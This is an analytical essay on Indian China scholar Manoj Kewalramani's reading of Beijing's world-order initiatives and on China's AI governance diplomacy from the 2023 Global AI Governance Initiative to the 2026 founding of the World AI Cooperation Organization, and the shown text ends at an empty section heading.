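# Manoj Kewalramani on China's Global AI Governance Initiative and AI diplomacy

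## How Kewalramani reads Chinese policy, and the world order Beijing is said to want

Chinese leader Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for governing artificial intelligence internationally, on 18 October 2023. It followed three broader Chinese proposals, on development, security and civilisation, that Beijing had used to court developing countries. Three weeks before Xi's announcement, Manoj Kewalramani, an Indian analyst of Chinese politics, had published an account describing those three proposals as a single attempt to change the norms of world politics.

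Kewalramani chairs the Indo-Pacific Studies Programme at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, where he is also the fellow for China studies. He spent more than a decade as a journalist in India and China, and now researches Chinese politics and how India and like-minded partners can deal with China's rise, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography, *Manoj Kewalramani* (2024). His main book, *Smokeless War* (2021), covers Beijing's political, economic and narrative response to COVID-19. His newsletter, Tracking People's Daily, breaks down the weekday editions of the Communist Party's newspaper and has over 10,000 subscribers, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Our Scholars keep busy. They write a lot of Newsletters*.

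### Reading the Party's newspaper

The newsletter grew out of research for the book. In the spring of 2020, Kewalramani wanted to know what the Party was telling its members about the pandemic, and it communicates with them through the People's Daily. The Party has nearly 100 million members, and other Chinese media repeat the newspaper's line, so a change in the paper's wording can be the first public sign of a change in policy.

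In *Manoj Kewalramani on Reading the People's Daily, Daily*, Kewalramani used the slogan "common prosperity" to explain to Peaple (2022) how he tracks when a phrase enters the newspaper, how often and in what setting it returns, and when it fades. "Common prosperity" became prominent in August and September 2021. For the rest of that year, articles kept explaining that it did not mean hard redistribution or a welfare state. In hindsight, Kewalramani took this as a sign of serious argument among officials. By May 2022 a trade union leader could use the phrase twice in an article without explaining it, and Kewalramani concluded that the leadership had demoted it. He told Landreth, in *How to read the People's Daily*, that he sometimes covers events the newspaper left out and asks whether the editors lacked space or the Party preferred not to draw attention to them. He checks what he reads against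 economic data and the work of foreign correspondents.

Read this way, party texts show official priorities, shifts of emphasis and sometimes the limits of permitted debate. Private intentions are harder to determine, partly because of secrecy. Kewalramani also told Peaple that vagueness is useful to those who write the texts, because a broad goal leaves local officials room to experiment and protects the top leaders from blame when something fails. He thought Xi probably could not define the details of some of his own goals. A slogan may therefore have no precise meaning for an analyst to recover.

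Timing is also hard to infer from official texts. In the same interview, Kewalramani said that regular readers had known early on that China would keep its zero-COVID policy. They were right for months, until the government abandoned it in December 2022. Even a single article can support two interpretations. When a long commentary in 2021 praised the diplomacy of Zhou Enlai, premier in the 1950s, Kewalramani first wondered whether somebody was telling Xi to be more personable. He then settled on a more ordinary explanation, that the Party wanted more attention paid to developing countries. He gave that example to Schneider in *How to Grok the CCP*, where he also warned that people who read only official texts come to believe that everyone in China thinks alike. He added that ministries sometimes interpret a central guideline very differently, so an analyst has to trace how it is carried out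 and what results.

### The argument of September 2023

In *China's Vision for a New World Order*, Kewalramani (2023) extended this kind of reading from the newspaper to leaders' speeches, policy documents and policy decisions. The paper, published on 27 September 2023, does not comment on the AI initiative. It mentions AI only in a list of "new frontiers" for security governance, alongside the deep sea, the polar regions and outer space.

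Kewalramani starts by defining world order. Realists see it as a balance of power among states, liberal institutionalists stress treaties and organisations, and constructivists add ideas and shared expectations. Kewalramani builds on the American diplomat Henry Kissinger, who drew on all three and reduced order to two components: legitimacy, meaning commonly accepted rules about what states may do, and power, which enforces restraint when the rules fail. Kewalramani places authority where the two overlap, as the exercise of power that others accept as rightful and do not experience as coercion. Great powers want authority above all, because they cannot create an order without it.

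A state that lacks authority can seek it by changing norms, the shared expectations about how states should behave. Kewalramani calls such a state a norm entrepreneur. It advocates a norm, persuades other states and shares its own experience. Once a critical mass of states accepts the norm as legitimate, a "norm cascade" follows and redefines proper conduct. In the last stage, states internalise the norm. Kewalramani judges that China has become an "aggressive norm entrepreneur" and that scholars who study its economic and military power have paid too little attention to this role.

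In Kewalramani's reading, Chinese leaders believe that the balance of power is moving east while risks to China grow. Xi speaks of four global deficits, in development, peace, governance and trust. Chinese foreign policy circles persistently debate whether to pursue self-reliance against a hostile United States or engage more deeply with the economies on which China's growth depends.

Kewalramani sets all this out as a single balance sheet of China's position as Beijing would see it:

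| | What Kewalramani lists |
|---|---|
| Strengths | Greater material capacity; the party-state's ability to mobilise people and resources; popular legitimacy at home; a large economy and domestic market; better technology and innovation |
| Weaknesses | Political friction and corruption; no control over core technologies; problems of political economy; too little hard power and "discourse power", the ability to set the terms of debate |
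| Opportunities | A stronger global footprint and image; relative American decline and anxious middle powers; populism and polarisation in liberal democracies; fading belief in universal values |
| Threats | American containment; middle powers balancing against China; a new cold war; economic and social strife that destabilises the regime |

Beijing calls its answer the "community of common destiny for mankind", which official translators now render as a "community with a shared future". Kewalramani traces the phrase in Chinese discourse to 2007. It became more important after Xi used it in Moscow in 2013, and its meaning gradually shifted from describing an interconnected world to calling for a more active Chinese foreign policy. A June 2023 law made building the community a legal duty of the state. The three initiatives are meant to put the idea into practice.

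Xi proposed the Global Development Initiative (GDI) at the UN General Assembly in September 2021 and tied it to the UN's development goals for 2030. It is the most tangible of the three initiatives. When Kewalramani wrote, 70 countries had joined its "Group of Friends" at the UN, and its pool contained 100 projects covering 40 countries, with 20,000 training places on offer. Its norms place development ahead of civil and political rights and require open access to technology, a point aimed at American restrictions. Kewalramani also infers purposes that Beijing does not announce. Lending for large infrastructure projects under the Belt and Road Initiative had drawn criticism abroad and lost its appeal at home, so a programme of training and shared experience would let China rebrand its economic diplomacy at lower cost. It would also present the Party to the Chinese public as the generous leader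 of a risen power.

The Global Security Initiative (GSI) followed in April 2022. It centres on "indivisible security", the claim that no state should make itself safer at another's expense, which Chinese diplomats use to condemn American alliances as Cold War relics. In January 2023, Kewalramani examined the initiative in the Takshashila Institution's *China’s Global Security Initiative* and found that Beijing had not yet spelled out any specific measures. A month later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), which listed 20 priorities for cooperation, but Kewalramani still called the initiative nebulous in September. By China's account, more than 90 countries and regional bodies had expressed "appreciation and support", but the initiative had no formal membership. He thought the lack of members was partly by design, since a formal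 group would look like the blocs that Beijing condemns, and partly a sign that developing countries were hesitant. He expected more police and military cooperation, and small-group meetings in which China could gather votes for its preferred norms at the UN. He doubted that China would commit force to guarantee a peace deal.

Kewalramani reads the Global Civilisation Initiative (GCI), launched in March 2023, as an attempt to change habits of thought. In the official text, Beijing calls for respect for the diversity of civilisations and offers "common values of humanity", which each civilisation may interpret for itself, in place of universal values. Kewalramani thinks this sounds benign but is harmful. In his view, if a civilisation decides what rights mean, governments can defend discrimination as heritage. If the state speaks for the civilisation, individuals lose their claim against the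 state. And if liberal values are merely Western, anyone who appeals to them looks like a foreign agent. Beijing would benefit because the Party's rule would face less ideological pressure.

The norms of sovereignty, non-interference and development-first rights appear in the documents themselves, but Kewalramani infers the implicit aims from how well those norms fit the Party's interests. His inferences are plausible, but the fit would look the same if officials had simply taken familiar domestic slogans abroad, and he himself notes that the GDI borrows phrases from domestic policy. A briefing by the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA, 2024) found no concrete steps in the GDI's concept paper beyond "enhancing" and "strengthening" coordination among existing bodies. The project pool shows that activity followed, though on a small scale. The tallies of supporters are weak evidence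 of a norm cascade, since a government can express appreciation without changing anything.

Kewalramani concludes that China wants an external environment that keeps the regime secure and favours its development, and that in pursuing this it is pushing global norms in a "fundamentally illiberal direction". His advice to liberal democracies, known by the acronym RACE, is to remedy protectionism, populism and polarisation at home; acknowledge the real benefits of Chinese projects that do not affect their own strategic interests; compete through investment, technology transfer, open markets and fairer representation in international bodies; and empower legislators, media and civil society in developing countries without lecturing them. The advice depends on his conceding, as many critics of China do not, that Beijing is right that developing countries face a development deficit and that their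 discontent with existing institutions has real sources.

### Replacing the institutions, or changing them from within

Kewalramani writes that Beijing seeks "fundamental institutional and normative changes", which could mean replacing bodies such as the UN and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), or keeping them and changing how they work.

Hope (2026), in *White Paper Promotes New World Order*, argues for the more radical reading of *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper that China's State Council Information Office released on 17 June 2026. Hope dismisses the white paper's repeated assurances that the present system need not be torn down as a red herring. It also repeats a commitment to a new global political and economic order, and the head of a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security has called the shift to the new system a historical inevitability.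 Other writers also see a large ambition. Chatham House (2025) found a clear counter-American framing in Chinese commentary on the community of common destiny and the three initiatives. Tsang (2026), in *What the West fails to grasp about China's strategy*, interprets "common destiny" as a goal that Xi pursues by winning over the Global South and taking Taiwan.

China's conduct is better evidence of the order it wants than its slogans are. In *Is China Building a Rival International Order and How Would We Know?*, Stephen and Scherzinger (2026) assembled 93 international institutions that China helped to found between 1990 and 2024. They asked whether these bodies cover security, trade and finance, draw members from the whole world, exclude the United States, bypass American-led institutions, favour autocracies and give China special privileges. Some results support the radical reading. China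 took a leading role in 43 of the 93, mostly under Xi, and the United States co-founded none of those 43. The two countries have not founded any institution together since 2012. But membership is mainly Asian, the tilt towards autocracies may only reflect the kinds of government common in the region, and only one of the treaty-based organisations, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, gives China special voting power. Stephen and Scherzinger conclude that a rival regional order exists but a rival global one does not yet. The absence of the United States is also ambiguous evidence, because Washington can refuse to join. China invited it into the bank, for example, and it opposed the project.

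China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, however, denies any wish to "overturn the existing international order" in its *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), which sets out Xi's later and more general plan for reforming international institutions. In the 2026 white paper, the Chinese government urges all countries to uphold the UN-centred system "instead of reinventing the wheel". These statements prove little about Beijing's intentions, for the reasons Kewalramani gave his interviewers.

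China's interests give a stronger reason to doubt that it wants to replace existing institutions. It holds a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, with a veto. As Stephen and Scherzinger note, it remains deeply invested in the World Bank and the IMF and has not called for their replacement, and it helped to found a stopgap appeals system for trade disputes until the World Trade Organization's own appeals body works again. Replacement would also be expensive, and Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes a government balancing global ambitions against financial restraint. Even Hope accepts that building a new system would probably fail and would alienate the countries whose support Beijing needs, and he expects Beijing to work largely through existing institutions.

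The evidence favours the view that Beijing wants to change existing institutions from within and build new ones alongside them. The white paper's call for a "new order" is weak evidence of a plan to replace existing institutions, since by Hope's own account Beijing first made that call in the 1980s. Swaine's *Chinese Views on Global Governance Since 2008–9*, written before any of the initiatives, also found proposals to adjust the order but none to overturn it.

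Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "order". Kewalramani holds that an order consists of accepted rules as well as power. By that definition, a state can seek a new order even if every existing organisation stays open. He takes a similar view in the later *China's Vision for World Order*, an undated summary that refers to events of April 2026, where he calls China a "selective revisionist" that preserves institutions and redefines their norms.

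The revision is uneven, however. The Chinese scholars Yan and Sun (2026) write in *The Desired Global Order from Beijing's Perspective* that Beijing wants a world without military alliances and with varying standards for judging whether a government is legitimate, but also a return to economic openness. China is defending an older liberal rule on trade against Washington, at least in its rhetoric, which fits poorly with the "illiberal direction" of the 2023 paper. Kewalramani partly addressed this in that paper, where he observed that China was building coercive instruments of its own while condemning Western economic coercion.

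## The October 2023 initiative and China's AI diplomacy to the end of 2025

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing in October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of governments that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. His audience came largely from developing countries. According to Xinhua's *Xi announces major steps to support high-quality Belt and Road cooperation* (2023), the initiative was part of the science and technology step, one of eight he promised at the forum. Xi had mentioned AI only briefly at the first forum in 2017 (The Diplomat, 2023).

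Beijing then took the text to the UN. In a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), ambassador Zhang Jun asked the Secretary-General to circulate it under five agenda items, ranging from technology for sustainable development to biological weapons. The UN issued the document on 30 October, two days before Britain opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, thought the timing helped China set the tone before the summit.

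The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi spoke. Chinese officials are very unlikely to have drafted the initiative in response to the new rules, but the earlier restrictions had been in force for a year.

A partial search of Kewalramani's newsletter found no comment by him on the October 2023 launch, the July 2024 UN vote or the July 2025 conference in Shanghai.

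### The text, clause by clause

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a preamble and eleven clauses. The clauses are not binding, and the text has no procedure for signing up.

On sovereignty, Beijing wants suppliers of AI products or services to other countries to "strictly abide by their laws". This puts the burden on exporters, and in October 2023 the best-known chatbots were American. A government that censors political speech could cite the clause to demand that a foreign chatbot censor it too. The clause therefore favours states with strict information controls, including China, although it would equally support European regulators against a Chinese supplier. Beijing also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "social systems". The wording on public opinion makes no exception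 for governments that manipulate their own citizens, but it appears in a clause about relations between states, and no one is responsible for investigating breaches.

Beijing then claims that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. The mention of social systems protects one-party states from the argument that undemocratic governments should not have the technology. Beijing also calls on governments to share knowledge and make AI available under open-source terms. That would help countries that cannot train large models, and it would most hurt companies that sell access to closed ones. However, the equal-rights clause obliges no one to provide the chips and electricity needed to develop AI.

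The same clause contains the initiative's most pointed language, in which Beijing opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The Diplomat read this as a reference to American sanctions and export controls, and argued that any country signing on would be taking a position against them. The first point is convincing, since the United States was the country restricting China's access to chips. The second is less certain, because a government can praise the initiative as a whole and keep its own export controls. The principle would also constrain China, which in August 2023 had begun to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips. Kewalramani had made a similar point about Chinese economic coercion in general a month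 before the launch.

On safety, Beijing proposes a system for testing AI by risk level, with stricter management of riskier systems. It wants developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, keep them under human control, and make it possible to review, monitor and trace them. A European or American regulator could accept most of these proposals, but they don't specify who runs the tests, what counts as high risk or what happens when a system fails. Traceability can help investigators find the source of an accident, but it can also help censors find the source of a text. On military AI, Beijing asks for a "prudent and responsible attitude", especially from major countries, but does not propose a ban.

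Other clauses cover privacy, ethics and discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. They would protect individuals if governments applied them strictly, but Beijing also wants cooperation to proceed with "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". A state accused of violating someone's privacy could cite that phrase in its defense.

The last clause is addressed to developing countries. Beijing wants them to have more representation and a greater voice in AI governance, and wants other states to help them close the gap in technology and in the capacity to regulate it. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, saw potential economic benefits for China in the Global South and a boost to its leadership among developing countries. China's interests are compatible with those of developing countries, since a ministry in a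 poor country may get training it needs while Chinese suppliers may gain a customer.

Beijing also supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. This commits governments only to talks, but the UN suits China, which can count on support from many developing countries in the General Assembly and holds a veto in the Security Council. The initiative also recommends making decisions by consensus, which would let any participant block a rule it disliked.

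The initiative seems to fit the world order that Kewalramani had described three weeks earlier, though this is an inference from his paper, and he did not make the comparison himself. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) presented the initiative as a way to advance the GDI, GSI and GCI, along with the community of common destiny. The initiative's wording is consistent with this, since the preamble contains the GSI's formula of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" and a later clause lists the GCI's "common values". The priority on sovereignty and development also matches the norms in Kewalramani's paper.

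However, shared phrases are limited evidence of a plan for AI. In October 2025, Kewalramani wrote in Tracking People's Daily (2025) that four points in a speech by Xi on women's development "basically align with his four major global initiatives". The speech also contained the same security formula. If officials use it for women's rights as well as for algorithms, it may show only that they draft every foreign policy text from a common stock of phrases. The clauses on chips and supply chains are more revealing because they address a specific problem China faces.

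### What China signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

On 1 November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to cooperate in identifying the risks. China gave up nothing by signing, since its own initiative already called for risk testing and human control. The declaration dealt mainly with the most advanced models, while China's initiative covered all AI and devoted much more space to AI access. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, backed plans to test new models before release.

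At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China attended the ministers' session but did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which 27 other countries and the European Union supported. The signatories agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks from advanced models, which was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. It is unclear from the missing signature whether the Chinese government objected to the statement or, if it did, to what. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined a separate set of voluntary safety commitments for developers.

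China was also among the more than 60 countries that signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025. India and France signed too, but the United States and Britain refused. *AI must serve humanity, not endanger it* (Kulkarni, 2026), an opinion piece in the state-owned China Daily, took the American refusal as evidence of little commitment to "AI for All". The British government said it refused because the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Since a country could reject the text for being too vague, China's signature is weak evidence that it is willing to accept constraints.

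At the three summits, China signed two broad declarations but did not join the more technical undertakings. Its participation in meetings organised by Western governments fits the view that Beijing wants to work within existing forums while building others.

### From principles to programmes

China had more influence over the agenda at the UN. On 25 June 2024 it submitted a draft General Assembly resolution on capacity building, meaning help with the training, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use AI and take part in governing it. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) lists the first co-sponsors, which included Algeria, Cambodia, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Venezuela, but no Western government. The 193-member Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 1 July as resolution 78/311, by which time it had more than 140 sponsors.

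The United States had sponsored its own resolution in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and China and the United States co-sponsored each other's texts. Fortune (2024) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the resolutions complementary. He said the American one was "more general" and the Chinese one focused on capacity building, and that he appreciated Washington's role.

China softened its language to get this result, either by necessity or by choice. In the resolution, governments advocate "an open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment", a phrase Zhang (2024) put at the top of the China Daily report *UNGA adopts proposal by China on AI*. The phrase can support a complaint about chip controls, but it is far milder than the 2023 attack on exclusive groups and coercive measures. The resolution also stresses ethics and human rights and does not address military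 applications, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

Li (2024) writes in *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation*, an article for the official Science and Technology Daily, that the resolution embodies the core principles of both the Global AI Governance Initiative and the GDI. That is accurate for the development clauses. But the 140 sponsors endorsed a text that omitted the initiative's most contentious demands, so they should not be counted as supporters of the whole initiative. The vote may belong to a norm cascade of the kind Kewalramani described, though this is an inference and not his own claim. If it does, the norm is that poorer countries deserve help with AI, which few governments had disputed. The vote is weak evidence of support for Beijing's views on sovereignty or export controls.

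Days after the vote, Premier Li Qiang opened the 2024 World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, which the People's Daily (2024) called an important step in implementing Xi's initiative. In New York in September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. China promised to hold ten training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. The pledge was modest, but unlike the 2023 text, it included a number and a date that outsiders could check. In December, China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends at the UN for AI capacity building, a format Beijing had already used for the GDI.

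The next large document came out at WAIC on 26 July 2025. ANSI (2025), the body that coordinates American technical standards, described the new plan as a 13-point roadmap with practical steps for carrying out the 2023 initiative, and noted that it appeared a few days after the White House's own AI Action Plan. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) does contain more detail than the earlier text, and several of the positions differ:

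| Subject | Initiative, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technological barriers | Opposes exclusive groups, monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | Calls for governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| Open source | Make AI available on open-source terms | Build cross-border communities and platforms, share technical documentation and agree compliance rules |
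| Safety | Tests by risk level; AI always under human control | Tests by risk level, information sharing, emergency response and platforms for recognising one another's safety assessments |
| Military use | Prudence, especially from major countries | No provision |
| Developing countries | More voice and assistance | Computing and power infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and shared datasets |
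| International bodies | Discuss a new institution within the UN | Support a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI governance |

The Action Plan is mostly about building and using AI. Its proposals include clean power, data centres, common standards for computing power, applications in industry and health care, and measures of energy and water efficiency. It favours countries that need infrastructure and the firms able to sell it to them, many of which are Chinese. Standards also matter commercially, because a country that builds its data centres to one specification will find it easier to keep buying compatible equipment. But Beijing backed dialogue among national standards bodies and the work of established organisations such as the International Telecommunication Union, rather than asking for standards of its own design.

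The plan is detailed but has no budget, deadlines or division of labour. It encourages "leading countries in AI" to provide laboratories and training without specifying what China will provide. Outsiders can verify the 2024 promise of ten courses more easily than anything in this longer document.

The 2023 initiative does not call AI a public good, but China's leadership later adopted the phrase. In April 2025 Xi said that AI could be a "global public good" and urged help for the Global South, Beijing Review reported. The Action Plan called AI an "international public good" in July, and Xi returned to the idea in November. Kewalramani traces slogans through the People's Daily in this way, but he did not make this finding himself; it is an inference drawn with his method. The phrase changes the argument about chip controls. If AI is a public good, a government that restricts access to it is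 withholding something from humanity, and Beijing can object without mentioning coercion.

### A new organisation and the Global Governance Initiative

At the same conference in July 2025, Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). He warned that AI could otherwise become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, Deutsche Welle). The government was tentatively considering Shanghai as the headquarters, according to an article reposted by CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. The article presented the proposal as a follow-up to Xi's 2023 initiative.

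The World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) is less closely linked to the 2023 initiative than the official account suggests. In 2023, Beijing backed discussions within the UN on an institution to govern AI, but the Chinese premier proposed WAICO at a Chinese conference, with its seat in Shanghai. The 13-point Action Plan published the same day does not mention the organisation. It calls the UN the "main channel" and supports the UN's scientific panel and dialogue, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. Beijing could reconcile the two approaches by leaving rules to the UN and practical cooperation to WAICO. But in his first comments on WAICO, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea on 1 November, Xi said it could set governance rules as well as boost cooperation, according to Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025).

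Between those two speeches, on 1 September 2025, Xi announced the Global Governance Initiative (GGI), his general proposal for reforming international institutions. He was speaking in Tianjin at a meeting of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (a security and economic group led by China and Russia) and its partners. CGTN's *SCO Tianjin Summit 2025* (2025) lists the GGI's five principles as equal sovereignty, the international rule of law, multilateralism, people-centred development and practical action. None is specific to AI, and most have a counterpart in the October 2023 text. Jamestown Foundation's *SCO Summit Focuses on Shaping Emerging Frontiers* treats the GGI as a further attempt to gain influence over international norms. It also reads the summit's speeches and documents as showing an ambition to shape rules for emerging fields such as AI.

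Later in September, China proposed an AI+ International Cooperation Initiative at a meeting on the GDI at UN headquarters. In the People's Daily article *How China's 'AI+' initiative is powering shared global growth*, Liu (2026) presents the initiative as part of a record of practical partnerships.

Kewalramani's newsletter covered these September announcements. On 25 September, he put the AI+ initiative in the headline of his daily digest, beside a five-year plan for the GDI. The 15 September headline included an article by Xu Jian on the implications of the GGI, and the 10 October headline included the views of a vice president of China Foreign Affairs University, as Tracking People's Daily's *Li Visits North Korea* (2025) shows. The headlines establish that he considered these items worth his readers' attention, but the opinions about the GGI are those of the Chinese writers he was covering.

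## Kewalramani's reading in 2026 and the founding of WAICO

In 2026 Kewalramani commented directly on AI governance in his introduction to a People's Daily interview with three Chinese scholars: Xue Lan, head of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance; Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University; and Song Guoyou, a professor at Fudan University. He translated their answers in the Tracking People's Daily edition *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. It probably came out between March and the end of June, since it also covers a law that China's legislature passed in March, to take effect on 1 July.

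Governments signed the treaty founding WAICO on 16 July, so the interview very likely records the expectations of prominent Chinese experts shortly before the signing. None of them mentions WAICO in the translated answers, although Li Qiang had proposed it a year before the signing.

### What Kewalramani took from the interview

Kewalramani mostly reports what the scholars seem to believe, though he calls Tang's proposed balance between national security, economic competition and openness "abstract". He writes that all three see "very little room at present" for a grand bargain on AI among the great powers. He attributes this to the early stage of the technology, the loss of trust between rival states and the role of private companies. He notes that the scholars still see room for narrower projects, such as joint control of military AI, health care, disaster relief and early warning of epidemics.

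He also finds "a general unease" about private companies. Tang worries that officials increasingly rely on AI to make decisions while a few firms control the underlying models and data. Song expects companies to resist a government-led system because they want market leadership and high profits.

Kewalramani's last takeaway is that the scholars offer interesting principles but show "deep scepticism" that these will produce effective governance. He finds it noteworthy that they all still back a UN-centred framework.

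The translated answers only partly support this summary. All three scholars describe great-power rivalry as a serious obstacle. The unease about companies comes from Tang and Song, though Song also wants more commercial cooperation across borders. Xue mainly blames governments. Xue and Song explicitly endorse the UN, but Tang does not mention it, and the newsletter has no reply from him to the question about breaking the deadlock. The "deep scepticism" is Kewalramani's interpretation. The newspaper had asked about the difficulties facing AI governance and China's 2023 initiative, so the scholars were bound to list obstacles.

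### Why the scholars expect slow progress

Xue says governments reached a consensus on climate change when relations between them were better, whereas AI took off just as geopolitical risks were rising. He accuses "a few countries" of cutting technological ties and closing off their research, which is the usual Chinese complaint about American policy. As a result, the states with the most advanced AI treat one another as competitors. Tang adds that governments disagree about data crossing borders, the review of online content and the powers of regulators.

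Rules also lag behind the technology. Xue sees gaps in the rules for generative AI and robots, and Song thinks it is too early to settle priorities for something that has not yet taken shape. Tang argues that regulators of trade or the climate can observe physical things, but algorithms, data, models and computing power give regulators no clear "governance anchor point". He overstates this for computing power, since chips and data centres are physical objects and Washington has been able to restrict chip sales.

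Xue also complains that too many institutions write guidelines. The UN, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and national governments all do so, and nobody coordinates them. Countries face a "maze of rules" that is costly to follow and sometimes contradictory.

Song's most surprising claim is that some countries with little AI of their own are not very enthusiastic about building a global system. He says they see little urgency because they have not yet felt the technology's effects. Chinese leaders usually describe their AI diplomacy as a response to demand from developing countries, yet the Party's newspaper published a scholar's view that part of this demand is weak. Song wants developing countries to help themselves instead of waiting for rich ones to treat them as equals. He suggests reliable electricity, cheaper AI products and shared training centres, and wants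 these countries to coordinate their demands through the UN, BRICS (a group of large emerging economies) and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

Tang warns the AI powers against exporting systems with particular values built in. A government that relies on a foreign company's cloud service or pre-trained model could become dependent in a new way, and Tang wants the languages and cultures of developing countries to shape future systems instead. He makes no exception for China. If a ministry abroad built its services on a Chinese model that avoided subjects censored in China, for example, it would import that censorship too. Kewalramani does not include the warning among his takeaways, though it bears on the claim, which also appears in his 2023 paper, that China wants to protect the diversity of civilisations.

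AI governance was a small part of Kewalramani's published work in this period. His newsletter, Tracking People's Daily, covered the views of Miao Wei, a former industry minister, in its 11 March edition, *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026). The Hindu published his essay "The world that China desires & is shaping" on 23 June, six days after Beijing's white paper on global governance. The Takshashila Institution lists seven articles that he wrote or co-wrote between December 2025 and mid-July 2026, including this essay, and none has AI in its title. A partial search of the newsletter found no edition on Xi's speech at WAIC on 17 July. The comparisons below between Kewalramani's reading and WAICO are therefore inferences.

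### The treaty and its members

Representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty in Shanghai, where WAICO has its headquarters. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the treaty defines WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its job is to promote both international cooperation on AI and "global governance". The ministry did not explain how members will vote, who will fund the organisation or whether its decisions will be binding.

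The first signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Several of these governments are close to Beijing and on poor terms with Washington. But the signatories are not all autocracies, since Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies with independent foreign policies.

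Xi announced the founding the next day, on his first visit to WAIC. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) lists three promises he made there. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years. It will also give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI weather-warning system, and set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

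The promises address the needs that Xue and Song had identified, but the training offer is modest. It comes to 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of the roughly 130 developing countries. The GDI had already offered 20,000 places by September 2023. Outsiders can at least check the numbers. Xi did not commit China to providing the electricity or computing power that Song put first.

Five more countries signed the treaty on 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, according to CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 4 November Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited "more Mekong countries" to join, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2026* (2026), which implies that some of China's close neighbours had not yet joined. Two days later,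 the NPC Standing Committee ratified the treaty for China in its *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026).

曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, reported on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify the WAICO treaty and that WAICO had 38 founding members by then. The foreign ministry's spokesman was still talking about setting WAICO up and getting it running. In that account, the latest official one before December 2026, WAICO had a treaty, a host city and a list of members, but no reported programme of its own.

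Thirty-eight countries are about a fifth of the UN's membership. Signing a treaty takes more commitment than expressing "appreciation" for one of Xi's initiatives, so the signatures are better evidence of support than Beijing's published tallies for the GSI. But more than 140 governments sponsored China's 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity building. Many governments that favour the general aim have evidently not joined WAICO so far. In the terms of Kewalramani's 2023 paper, there is no sign yet of a norm cascade around the organisation.

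India probably stayed out. Chinese official accounts of the signing name Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia but not India. They do not give a full list, but Beijing would have had good reason to publicize the membership of the world's most populous country. India also has its own diplomatic ambitions in AI, and in February 2026 it hosted the most recent of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, in New Delhi. In June, Anushka Saxena described the Global South in the Indian Express as becoming "another India-China arena". The Takshashila Institution lists the article alongside Kewalramani's.

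### Whether WAICO supports the UN or competes with it

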